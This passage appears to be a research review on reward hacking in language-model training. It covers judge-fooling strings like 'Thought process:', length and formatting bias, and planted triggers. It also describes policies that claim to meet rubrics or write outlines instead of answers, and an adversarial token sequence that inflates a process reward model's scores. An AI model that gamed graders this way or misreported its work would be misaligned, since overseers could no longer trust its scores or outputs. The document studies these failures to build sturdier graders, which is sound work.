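Zhao and colleagues also trained judges to resist the master keys. They started with an existing set of 160,000 graded responses. For 20,000 of the questions, they had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution, kept only its first sentence and labeled it NO. A typical first sentence states that the solver must find the mode, median and average of some donations, but gives no answer. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on the combined data, which excluded the ten test strings.

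The smaller of the two retrained judges, Master-RM-7B, accepted the strings 0.1% of the time on average and 2.9% in the worst case. On ordinary responses, its verdicts matched those of human graders as closely as GPT-4o's did, so it had not simply learned to output NO more often.

The added examples account for only part of the improvement. Multi-sub RM was trained from the same base model on the original 160,000 examples, without the truncated solutions, and its average was already down to 1.1% from the base model's 12.6%. The added examples mainly lowered the worst case, from 11.5% to 2.9%.

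Gupta and Joshi point out that these tests were all offline, so no policy trained against the new judges. A policy in training may produce strings that nobody thought to test. They describe a study by Li, Wu and Liu that did test retrained judges during GRPO training. Fine-tuning a judge on strings known to fool it cut the average number of false positives from 655 to 42 over ten runs and prevented all eight collapses seen with the original judge. But a further search found new strings that the retrained judges accepted between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

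### Why a policy may never find a known flaw

A judge can accept a string very often without any policy learning to exploit it. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with a rule-based checker and a small judge that reviewed the checker's rejections. Nonsense responses often fooled one of the judges, the off-the-shelf DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, in offline tests, but the policy did not exploit it. Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned this model into a more accurate judge, which the policy did exploit. The policy's best average score on mathematics benchmarks was 55.6 with the fine-tuned judge and 57.3 with the original.

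Lyu and colleagues offer an explanation. Training can reinforce a pattern only if the policy writes it and the judge accepts it, so they multiply the two rates:

exposure = N × propensity × FPR

N is the number of responses in each training step. Propensity is the share of the starting policy's responses that consist mainly of the pattern, and FPR is the share of problems on which the judge accepts the pattern. Exposure is therefore the expected number of times per step that the pattern earns a reward at the start of training.

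One of their runs used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the judge and 256 responses per step. The researchers tracked two patterns, a lone "{" and "Thought process:".

"{": 256 × 0.0246 × 0.69 ≈ 4.3

"Thought process:": 256 × 0.0066 × 0.86 ≈ 1.5

The judge accepts "Thought process:" more often than "{", so an audit of the judge alone would rank "Thought process:" as the greater danger. But the policy writes "{" almost four times as often, which gives "{" about three times the exposure. The policy exploited "{" first, at step 40, and "Thought process:" at step 50. By the end of the run, "Thought process:" had replaced "{".

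The takeover happens because GRPO compares each response with the others in its group. When nearly every response is "{", the average reward approaches 0.69, and a pattern that the judge accepts 86% of the time earns more than that on average. Exposure is measured on the starting policy, so it predicts which exploit appears first but not which one persists through training.

### Testing the prediction

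Lyu and colleagues tested the idea on 14 kinds of pattern. Some are empty, including lone symbols, random characters and reasoning openers. Others assert that the answer is correct or imitate instructions to the grader. The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, produced these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses by itself, so the researchers planted them. They fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct solutions, after replacing some of the solutions with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. The researchers rotated these percentages across three versions of the policy, so that every pattern appeared at every percentage, regardless of how often the judges accepted it.

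They then ran GRPO 36 times with seven judges, all given the reference answer. Three runs were controls with nothing planted. They counted a pattern as exploited once the share of responses that contained it and were accepted despite being wrong had risen by at least five percentage points at two checks in a row.

Policies exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, they first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. That pattern also had the highest false positive rate in six of those runs and the highest propensity in two. No policy exploited a pattern with an exposure below 1.92.

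The same calculation explains what Huang and colleagues saw. Their fine-tuned judge is more accurate than the original model on ordinary responses, but it accepts "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original, and "Thought process:" on 61%, compared with 37%. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. Even patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 were not exploited on problems it had solved five to seven times. GRPO assigns a larger advantage to an accepted answer when acceptances are rare, and Lyu and colleagues calculate that the advantage for an accepted exploit was about 2.6 times as large on the hard problems.

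For training to reinforce it, an exploit also has to score better than the policy's ordinary answers. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19 to 23% of all responses to hard problems and 61 to 67% of all responses to easy ones. A string that passes 60% of the time is well above average on the hard problems but slightly below average on the easy ones, where training would discourage it.

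The main weakness of this evidence is that Lyu and colleagues had to plant the patterns, which made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in most runs. Without planting, no pattern's exposure could have exceeded 0.03, about 70 times too low, and the three control runs showed no exploitation. They partly address this with six further runs, including the one in the calculation above. In each, they planted only two patterns, at 3 to 3.8% of the examples in total, and chose pairs that exposure ranked differently from FPR or propensity. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern would be exploited first in all six runs.

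The policy was also small, the problems all had whole-number answers, and training lasted only 300 steps. The 12 runs with exploitation started from three versions of the policy, so they aren't 12 independent tests. The results are good evidence about which of several known patterns a policy will exploit first, but much weaker evidence about how a policy comes to write such text. A larger policy may also find a pattern that isn't yet known.

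Collapse can happen without planting, as it did in the run that ended in "Thought Process:". Gupta and Joshi report that in the study by Li, Wu and Liu, five of ten runs on MATH collapsed, mostly onto empty outputs and within about 170 steps. A plausible reason is that these outputs are close to what policies already write. A policy that often begins with an opener only has to stop early to produce one of them.

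### Triggers that pay only some of the time

Egashira and colleagues planted the flaw in the grader themselves. The trigger word "python" ruined the arithmetic of their smaller policies and of a larger model, OLMo3-32B.

They also varied how reliably the trigger worked. When the grader accepted "python" 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. The Qwen policy started to collapse but began to recover after about step 100. At 50%, the policies did not exploit the trigger and learned almost as well as with an exact grader.

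Gupta and Joshi attribute this last result to the trigger's conditional advantage being too low. That can't be right as stated, because conditional advantage comes from exact grading and doesn't depend on how often the trigger earns reward. A likelier explanation is that correct answers earned the reward every time and "python" only half the time. Once the policy was right more than half the time, a wrong answer containing "python" scored below the group's average. The same condition kept exploits from spreading on easy problems in Lyu and colleagues' experiments.

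Some flaws are hard to exploit because the policy can't trigger them reliably. In another test, Egashira and colleagues made the grader accept any response whose length fell within a set range. In most cases the false positive rate stayed below 30%, and the policies learned more slowly but otherwise normally. Policies exploited the flaw most when the range was wide or near 300 tokens, roughly the length that responses reach under exact grading.

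Occasional exact grading can limit the damage without removing the exploit. When a trigger such as "Certainly" would otherwise have stalled training, using an exact grader on every tenth step preserved most of the learning. The "python" trigger was more harmful, and preventing collapse required exact grading on every second step. In most cases the policies still used the trigger in nearly every response, but they learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

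## Do longer answers earn more reward whether or not they are right?

Longer answers have often earned more reward, and some 2023 reward models gave most of the extra reward for length alone. Current graders vary, and some give long answers lower scores. Length is easier to exploit than an empty string because a policy's sampled answers always differ in length, so training can act on a grader's length preference from the first batch.

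### How a reward model comes to prefer length

People often prefer the longer of two answers, sometimes with good reason, because it covers more. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that the longer answer won 55.7% of comparisons in WebGPT (open-ended questions), 59.6% in a Stack Exchange set (technical questions) and 63.1% in RLCD (synthetic conversations), all public preference datasets. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) found that the longer answer won about 60% of the time in a mixture of 700,000 pairs.

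A reward model only has to predict which answer people preferred. Liu and colleagues point out that if people preferred the longer answer 80% of the time, a model could be 80% accurate by counting tokens. And if length and quality always rose together, no amount of such data would show whether people cared about length or quality.

A reward model's preference for longer answers can be much stronger than the imbalance toward them in its training data. On WebGPT, the correlation between reward and length among answers to the same question was 0.72. Singhal and colleagues link this to a small number of easy examples. Their reward models gave the two answers in most training pairs nearly equal scores, and the confident predictions mostly favored the longer answer, including most of the confident mistakes.

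As Gao and colleagues observed, optimization then pushes length well past the point where it helps.

### A reward that measured only length

Singhal and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama policies with PPO on each dataset and asked how much of the gain in reward came from length. They grouped answers from before and after training into length bands 20 tokens wide, then compared the average reward before and after training within each band. Answers in the same band are about equally long, so a gain within a band can't come from length.

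They also replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores the question and the content of the answer:

reward = 1 − |length/L − 1|

L is a target length, set at 156 tokens for WebGPT. An answer of 78 tokens earns 0.5 and one of 156 tokens earns 1, whatever they contain. The win rates below come from LLM judges that compared each trained policy with its starting model.

| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
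|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after training with the reward model | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain within length bands | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate after training with the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after training with the length formula | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The 2% figure is uncertain because few WebGPT answers from before and after training fell into the same length bands. The figure was 15% in a run with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the answers shorter. The Stack Exchange answers were already close to the length limit, so there was less room to raise reward by lengthening them.

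The similar win rates are more surprising. The length formula's scores don't depend on the correct answer, yet the judges liked the policies it produced about as well as those trained with a real reward model. The judges may have had a length bias too, but that can't be the whole explanation. On WebGPT and RLCD, sampling eight answers from the starting model and keeping the longest gave longer answers than the length formula did, but these won only 48% and 52% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty ruled out repetitive text, so the policy had to reach the target length by being more descriptive. These win rates don't measure the policies' factual accuracy.

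### Correcting a judge for length

LLM judges had the same weakness. AlpacaEval, a popular benchmark, has GPT-4 Turbo compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that the baseline model won 22.9% of comparisons with its own standard answers when prompted to be concise, and 64.3% when prompted to give as much detail as possible.

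Their correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(win) = logistic(model + φ × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + instruction)

The first term represents the model's general quality. The middle term represents the effect of length, where φ is the estimated strength of the effect and the tanh function makes it level off as the length difference grows. The last term allows for some instructions being harder than others. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length difference to zero and recalculate the win rate to estimate what the judge would have decided if both answers had been equally long.

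With the correction, the same prompt changes moved the baseline model's win rate only between 41.9% and 51.6%. The benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous models' answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Some manipulation was still possible, as *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) raised one model's corrected win rate from 23% to 29% by changing the requested length.

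The regression can't separate padding from useful content that comes with length, so it removes any advantage from either.

### Added information or padding?

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, used a GPT-4 judge to separate the effect of length from that of information. When they tripled an answer's length by pasting it three times, it lost to the original more often than it won. Answers filled with broad, unrelated detail also lost. Answers written to cover every relevant aspect beat the originals, which beat concise versions. This judge evidently rewarded added information and penalized obvious padding.

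But an informative answer can still be wrong. Hu and colleagues measured information by conditional entropy, roughly how unpredictable the text is given the instruction, and an invented statistic can score as high on that measure as a real one. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested judges on pairs of answers about images, where the more informative answer was sometimes the wrong one. The judges were right more than 65% of the time when the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of pairs, but their accuracy fell to slightly above chance when the researchers raised that share to 50%. Much of their earlier accuracy had therefore come from choosing the more informative answer.

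So a longer answer has to contain something relevant to the question to earn more reward from these judges, but what it adds doesn't have to be true. A judge that checks each added claim wouldn't reward the false ones.

In experiments, it is hard to lengthen an answer without adding content. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to be more verbose while keeping other features the same, and graders preferred the verbose version 60.1% of the time. But one of their examples expands a sentence on the benefits of exercise by adding jogging, a daily duration and the stress hormone cortisol, so some of the preference may have been for the added content.

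### Length bias in newer graders

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) varied length while holding correctness fixed. For each grade-school mathematics question, they collected a wrong answer of about 184 words and a correct one of about 171, then had a model lengthen the correct answer to about 477 words. In all five reward models they tested, the longer version changed how often the correct answer scored higher than the wrong one, which should not happen in a model without length bias.

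The oldest, a 2023 model built on DeBERTa, chose the correct answer no more often than chance when answers were of ordinary length, but usually chose it when that answer was lengthened. Since the model couldn't tell right from wrong at ordinary length, it would presumably have favored a lengthened wrong answer too.

Several newer reward models had the opposite bias and often preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such curation can overcorrect. A simple correlation between length and reward would not have revealed this bias in one of the models, Skywork-Llama-8B. Its rewards still rose with length across a general test set (a rank correlation of 0.27), perhaps because the better answers there tended to be longer.

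LLM judges also differ in how much they favor length. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test, compared how strongly judges and people prefer longer responses. GPT-4o-mini favored length 11.3 points more than people did and Llama 3.3 70B 9.9 points more, while Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini favored it about 2 points less. These four models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures may not hold for the newest judges. In some recent training runs against mathematics judges, the wrong answers the judge accepted were shorter than those it rejected.

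### Removing length from the reward

One remedy is to balance the data so that longer answers win no more often than shorter ones. Singhal and colleagues tried this, with mixed results. On Stack Exchange, balancing removed the correlation between reward and length, and the resulting policy wrote shorter answers that judges preferred to the standard policy's. On WebGPT, it also removed the correlation, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

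Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, instead gave the reward model two outputs, one for quality and one for length. They trained the sum of the two to predict which answer people preferred, while encouraging the length score to correlate with the number of tokens and discouraging the quality score from doing so. They then discarded the length score and trained the policy on the quality score. The rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy on held-out preferences fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%.

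Much of the length bias remained. The new reward model matched people's preferences 82.4% of the time when they had preferred the longer answer, but only 45.4% of the time when they had preferred the shorter one. The second figure is up from 39.3% for an ordinary reward model but still below chance. This is probably because the method removes the correlation between length and reward across a batch of different prompts, which can leave a length preference between two answers to the same prompt. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found this kind of mismatch in another published correction. It cut the overall correlation from 0.316 to 0.037, but the four newer reward models they tested now favored shorter answers when comparing answers to the same prompt.

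The RRM method of Liu and colleagues pairs prompts with answers written for other prompts, without needing a list of biases. It counts an answer written for the prompt as better than a borrowed one, even if people had originally rejected the first and chosen the second. It counts two borrowed answers as a tie. An off-topic answer now loses to an on-topic one even if it is longer and better formatted, so length and formatting predict the winner less well.

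Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. The table compares the corrected AlpacaEval win rates of policies trained with three reward models.

| Reward model | Average length (characters) | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2,416 | 33.5% |
| ODIN | 1,559 | 48.3% |
| RRM | 1,723 | 52.5% |

However, RRM's accuracy on reasoning questions fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. The borrowed answers train a reward model to recognize whether an answer is relevant, which doesn't help it choose between two relevant answers when one is wrong.

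*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents Crome, a method that adds training pairs of answers that differ in substance. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one of them. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. Crome also places pairs of answers under an unrelated question and trains the reward model to score them equally. With the same 9-billion-parameter base model, Crome reached 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 82.5% for RRM. On reasoning, Crome reached 94.4% and RRM reached 87.3%.

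Crome remained sensitive to wording. On a test that rewrites prompts and answers without changing their meaning, its accuracy was 19.8% lower than on RewardBench, only slightly smaller than RRM's 21.5% drop. The test includes paraphrases, irrelevant text and many other changes, so it doesn't isolate the effect of length.

Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the padded or otherwise inflated answer is marked as the worse one. Across five biases, including length, the reward model then disagreed with most human raters in 32.5% of cases, down from 39.4%. Without retraining the reward model, Fein and colleagues subtracted the direction in its internal activations that separates long answers from short ones. When the corrected models picked the best of 64 answers to mathematics questions, average accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

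Removing the length bias can also cause a different problem. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO and subtracted a penalty for each token from the reward. The average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, but the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, training changed neither confidence nor accuracy. They argue that the penalty discouraged hedging, which adds tokens and which reward models tend to score lower anyway. Shorter answers may also have hurt accuracy directly, if the policy reasoned less before answering.

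They also prove that tests on a fixed set of responses can't show whether a bias has gone or has moved to another feature. To find out, developers have to train a model or select answers with the corrected reward, then examine the resulting answers, including features they weren't trying to change. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods and found that none came with enough reported evidence to rule out such a shift.

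## Can formatting and claims of correctness raise the score of a wrong answer?

Both formatting and claims of correctness can raise the score of a wrong answer. Formatting has done so even when the judge's prompt included the correct answer. A layout the judge favors makes a wrong answer more likely to be accepted but doesn't guarantee it. Claims of correctness have led graders to give full marks to responses that left out everything the question asked for.

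### A policy that learned a layout

The most detailed case of formatting was found by accident. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes an anomaly in a set of 16 GRPO runs that combined four models with four reward mixtures. One run trained Qwen3-4B only on HotpotQA, a factual question set. GPT-4o compared each response with the reference answer and marked it correct, incorrect or not attempted, and only "correct" earned a reward.

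For about 400 steps, little changed. Then, within a few hundred steps, the share of responses the judge accepted rose from about 30% to 95% on HotpotQA and from about 5% to 95% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions the policy had never trained on. None of the other 15 runs behaved this way.

Su then searched 150 of the final policy's SimpleQA responses for the reference answer or its significant words. The judge had accepted 31.3% of the responses, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer. Su doesn't explain why 31.3% is so far below the 95% on the training curve. The published percentages imply the following counts.

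| | Starting model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Responses containing the reference answer | 12 | 10 |
| Of these, accepted by the judge | 7 | 7 |
| Responses without the reference answer | 138 | 140 |
| Of these, accepted by the judge | 1 | 40 |

By this check, the false-positive rate rose from under 1% to 29%, and discrimination fell from about 0.58 to 0.41. The discrimination figures are rough because the true-positive rates behind them rest on a dozen responses or fewer. The judge still accepted correct answers more often than wrong ones, so the reference answer still mattered under the new style.

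When Su had GPT-4o grade the same responses five times, it accepted between 32% and 34% each time, and at least 95% of the responses got the same grade in all five rounds. Random variation in the judge therefore doesn't explain the result. Something stable about the question, the reference answer or the wording must determine which wrong answers pass. Su didn't change the reference answers, so the experiment can't show whether the same responses would have passed if other answers had been correct.

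On HotpotQA, 59% of the policy's responses had headers and 55% had a section labeled "Key context", compared with at most 22% and 13% in any other run. Su calls these sections fabricated but also says the new style left the factual content of the answers unchanged. These claims can't both be quite right, because invented background is content. It may also have made a wrong answer more believable.

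### The reformatting test

To isolate the effect of layout, Su had GPT-4o add headers, bullets and structure to existing responses without changing the answers. The same judge then graded the new versions. Su repeated the test with GPT-5 in place of GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of responses the judge accepted.

| Policy | Questions | Original | Reformatted by GPT-4o | Reformatted by GPT-5 |
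|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | SimpleQA | 5.3 | 17.3 | 20.0 |
| Trained on mathematics only | SimpleQA | 3.3 | 14.7 | not given |
| Trained on a mixture | SimpleQA | 4.7 | 16.7 | 22.0 |
| Trained on HotpotQA only | SimpleQA | 31.3 | 41.3 | 30.0 |
| Starting model | HotpotQA | 24.0 | 31.3 | 36.0 |
| Trained on a mixture | HotpotQA | 24.0 | 36.7 | 39.3 |
| Trained on HotpotQA only | HotpotQA | 50.7 | 46.7 | 45.3 |

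Reformatting raised the acceptance rate of the ordinary policies by 7 to 17 points. For the policy that had learned the layout, it lowered the rate in three of four comparisons. Su argues that this policy's responses already had the style the judge favored most, so any change moved them away from it. That doesn't fit the remaining comparison, in which GPT-4o's reformatting raised the same policy's acceptance rate on SimpleQA by 10 points, nearly as much as it raised the other policies' rates.

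GPT-4o and GPT-5 may have corrected some answers while reformatting them, since both know far more facts than a model with 4 billion parameters. The larger gains with GPT-5 fit this explanation. Searching the reformatted responses for the reference answers would help test it, but Su reports no such search.

The search is also a crude way to check responses against the gold answer. It can miss a correct paraphrase or count a response as correct when it mentions the right name but gives another answer. But these errors are unlikely to explain a jump from 1 accepted wrong answer to 40. A bigger limitation is that the exploit appeared in a single run, so the case shows that a policy can learn to use style to get a judge's approval, but not how often this happens.

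Su later replaced the judge's long prompt, which contained worked examples and many special rules, with five lines asking whether the two answers mean the same thing. The problem has not appeared in any later run. But it had appeared in only one of the 12 runs trained against the old prompt, so the shorter prompt may not be why it hasn't recurred.

### Rephrasing solutions that a grader scored step by step

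The opposite test is to remove a trained policy's style and measure how much reward disappears. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, did this with process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on problems from the 2024 AIME. The grader, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, estimates at each step how likely the solution is to succeed, and they used its estimate at the last step as the reward.

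The reward climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. The researchers then took the policy's solutions to the 2025 problems and had them reworded without changing the mathematics. The average rewards were:

- starting policy: 0.246
- trained policy: 0.641
- trained policy, reworded: 0.472

Rewording removed 0.169 of the 0.395 that training had added, or 43%. Gupta and Joshi cite this figure as evidence that process reward models give more weight to surface form than to valid logic.

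Style accounts for 43% of the gain, but almost all of the gain came from reward hacking. Tiwari and colleagues call the other 57% a content component because it remained after the solutions were reworded, but accuracy was below 4%, so very little of that content can have been correct reasoning. They describe the solutions as elaborate and flawed.

In a separate test, rewording hardly affected the scores of solutions that no policy had optimized. The average fell by 0.02 with the 7-billion-parameter version of the Skywork grader and by 0.01 with another process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The comparison is imperfect because the policy trained against the smaller Skywork model, but it suggests that training can reveal stylistic preferences that tests on ordinary solutions miss.

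An attack on the smaller Skywork grader comes closer to showing that an exploit works whatever the correct answer is. The researchers searched for a 100-token sequence that raised the scores of flawed solutions to eight problems. The resulting sequences consisted mostly of formatting tokens and connectives such as "Therefore" and "Thus". Appending the sequence to flawed solutions to eight new problems raised their average score from 0.305 to 0.924. The same sequence worked on problems with different answers, so it can't have helped by supplying the right one. But the attack required access to the grader's internals. It also barely worked on the larger Skywork model, where the average rose only from 0.320 to 0.377, and it lowered the score on the Qwen grader.

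The Qwen grader resisted this attack, but the policy still learned to exploit the grader during training. The grader looks for the first wrong step in a solution, and the policy learned to write one sentence promising to solve the problem and then stop, so there was no wrong step to find. The reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to zero.

The Qwen grader and the larger Skywork grader both respond to some errors. When Tiwari and colleagues changed the numbers in a question and left the solution alone, the average score fell by 0.85 with the Qwen grader and 0.45 with the Skywork grader. Their conclusion that these models are "fluency detectors rather than reasoning verifiers" is therefore too strong. The policies found responses whose faults the graders missed.

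### Claims to have met the rubric

A response can also claim to be correct. The same claim can be made whatever the correct answer is, because it doesn't say what the answer is. A judge should give it no weight, but rubric judges sometimes treat a response's statement that it meets a criterion as evidence that it does.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, saw this on science questions. They compared two ways of preparing a policy before reinforcement learning. In one, the policy imitated complete answers by a stronger model that had seen the rubric and been told to maximize its score. In the other, called on-policy distillation, the policy wrote its own responses and learned to match the stronger model's probabilities for each next token. Both policies then trained with GRPO, with Qwen3-32B as the rubric judge.

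The policy that started by imitating answers increasingly described its responses instead of writing them. Asked to derive a Boltzmann distribution, a formula from statistical physics, it stated that the derivation was present, factual and clearly labeled, and ended with "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave it a perfect score. The distilled policy wrote out formulas for the same question and scored 0.648.

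To measure the effect, the researchers searched for phrases that mentioned the rubric or praised the response, then had the same judge regrade the responses that contained them. This time they instructed the judge to give no credit for claims alone and to quote supporting text for each content criterion it marked as met. They also removed credit where the quotation was missing or contained only a heading or a request for an answer.

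| After 600 steps of reinforcement learning | Started from imitation | Started from distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Responses flagged | 75.2% | 1.7% |
| Original average score | 0.830 | 0.894 |
| Average score after regrading | 0.404 | 0.889 |

The new instructions alone brought the average down to 0.422, which accounts for nearly all of the drop in the first column. So the judge could recognize most of the empty claims once it had to look for evidence.

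The second column is a weaker control than it seems, because unflagged responses kept their original scores and regrading could hardly have changed the distilled policy's average. In a better test, GPT-4o-mini graded every response to a separate set of questions under similarly strict instructions. Distilled policies of two sizes scored 0.735 and 0.829, so strict grading doesn't give low scores to answers that contain the required content. But policies that started from imitation scored 0.682 and 0.815 in the same test, far above 0.404, so the size of the problem evidently depends on the model, the stage of training or the judge.

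The claims of correctness probably came from the answers the policy was trained to imitate. A model told to maximize a rubric score may add assurances to a good answer, and once a policy copies them, reinforcement learning can amplify them. Wang, Shi and colleagues did another run without telling the stronger model to maximize the score. That policy learned a different exploit, which was to write outlines of answers. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmentation, it produced instructions to "Provide a quantitative example" and to discuss the effects on performance, and scored 30 out of 30. By step 896, a search for such instructions flagged 42.6% of its responses, and regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

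The outlines name the topics a good answer would cover, so they depend on the question but not on what is true about those topics.

### How quickly policies find a planted preference

In ordinary training, a judge's preferences are unknown and mixed together. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made them visible by adding one preference at a time. One judge graded each response against the rubric. Another checked only for a chosen feature, and the reward was

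reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

The bonus rewarded particular words, a tone that included blessings, self-praise, and a fixed structure such as exactly three sections. Because it ignored correctness by design, the experiment shows which preferences a policy will find, but not which ones real judges have. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on health questions from HealthBench and instruction-following tasks from VerInstruct. They dated the start of hacking to the step at which the bonus had clearly pulled the reward away from the rubric score and the rewarded feature had become common in high-scoring responses.

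| Tasks | Feature | Hacking began at step | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| HealthBench | Fixed structure | never | |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed structure | 301 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| VerInstruct | Tone | never | |

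The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and bad responses during the first 60 steps. A ratio of 1 means the feature was equally common in both, and a ratio below 1 means it was more common in bad responses. Self-praise had the lowest ratio on both sets of tasks, and policies took the longest to exploit it. This resembles what Egashira and colleagues found with trigger phrases, which did less harm when they were rare and appeared with worse answers. With only six cases, the link between low ratios and slow exploitation is suggestive. It also isn't exact, since the feature with the highest ratio was the third to be exploited.

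Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect the policies never exploited the other two preferences because blessings are rare in instruction-following tasks and the fixed structure is rare in health answers. With longer training, the policies might have exploited them.

A preference that the policy found late could still do harm. On HealthBench, training without a planted preference raised the policy's score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. Because this is below the starting model's score, it counts as reward hacking even under Laidlaw and colleagues' strict definition. Once the policy had found the fixed structure, it spread more slowly than the other features. Qwen3-4B could produce that structure on request only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the others.

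### Formatting in people's votes

Reward models can learn to favor formatting from human preferences. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analyzed 137,113 votes from compar:IA, a French government website where people compare two anonymous chatbot answers. After adjusting for which model wrote each answer and for other formatting, they found that a lead of one standard deviation in bold text was associated with 19% higher odds of winning, compared with 9% for headers, 7% for lists and 3.5% for emoji. Training a policy against a reward model can amplify such preferences. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports that a policy trained against its English reward model used many more headers, bold phrases and lists than before training, and attributes this to the reward model's existing preference for them.

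Chatbot leaderboards try to remove the effect with style control. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, 2024) added terms for length, headers, bold text and lists to the Bradley–Terry formula, much as AlpacaEval corrects for length. Each term is the difference between the two answers divided by their sum, so 520 tokens against 500 counts as 0.02 and 40 against 20 counts as 0.33. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added terms for emoji and emotional tone. Arena, as the site is now called, publishes four of its leaderboards with and without style control, while compar:IA applies it by default. In July 2026, style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st on compar:IA and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. Yet Zilinskas and colleagues found no evidence that controlling for formatting makes the ranking a better measure of ability. The adjusted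 ranking correlated slightly or moderately less with each of seven capability benchmarks than the raw ranking did, though the differences could be due to chance.

### Is good layout part of a good answer?

If formatting makes an answer more useful, a grader that rewards it isn't making a mistake. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a review of 103 studies in which headings, emphasis and similar cues helped people learn from instructional material. In their own data, bold text was most strongly associated with winning in requests for advice and summaries, where it helps readers find the main points quickly. It had no clear association with winning in translation, where emphasis serves little purpose. Models that people rate highly also tend to format more, so controlling for style may remove some real quality along with the bias.

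This defense works when a score is meant to measure how readable or useful an answer is, but not when it is meant to measure correctness. Su's judge only had to decide whether an answer matched the reference, and adding a header doesn't make a wrong name match. Likewise, clear labels deserve credit under a rubric that asks for them, but they can't replace a missing derivation.

Many rubrics add points for correctness and points for presentation into one score. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for the correct result and 1 point for each of five features of presentation. A wrong answer with perfect presentation earns 5 points out of 10, the same as a correct answer with none of those features. Developers could avoid this by giving points for presentation only to answers that pass a check for correctness. That would help only if presentation didn't influence the check itself, and the judge in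 Su's run was checking only correctness.

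## Does sycophancy ignore the truth or follow the user's belief?

Sycophancy ignores the truth and follows the user's belief. A sycophantic answer fits what the user believes or wants, so a grader that rewards agreement gives it the same score whether the user is right or wrong. But users' beliefs differ, so the policy has to infer the user's opinion from the prompt and can't rely on one fixed text, as it can with "Thought process:" or a favored layout.

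### A grader that rewards only agreement

Suppose users ask a policy 100 yes-or-no questions and include their own answer each time. The users are right 80 times. The policy is right 70% of the time, whether the user is right or wrong.

| | Policy agrees | Policy disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| User is right (80 questions) | 56 correct answers | 24 wrong answers |
| User is wrong (20 questions) | 6 wrong answers | 14 correct answers |

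A grader that accepts every agreeing answer and rejects the rest accepts 56 of the 70 correct answers and 6 of the 30 wrong ones. Its TPR is 80% and its FPR is 20%, so its discrimination is 0.60, although it never checks whether an answer is true. If users are right with frequency u and the policy's accuracy doesn't depend on theirs, then

discrimination = u − (1 − u) = 2u − 1

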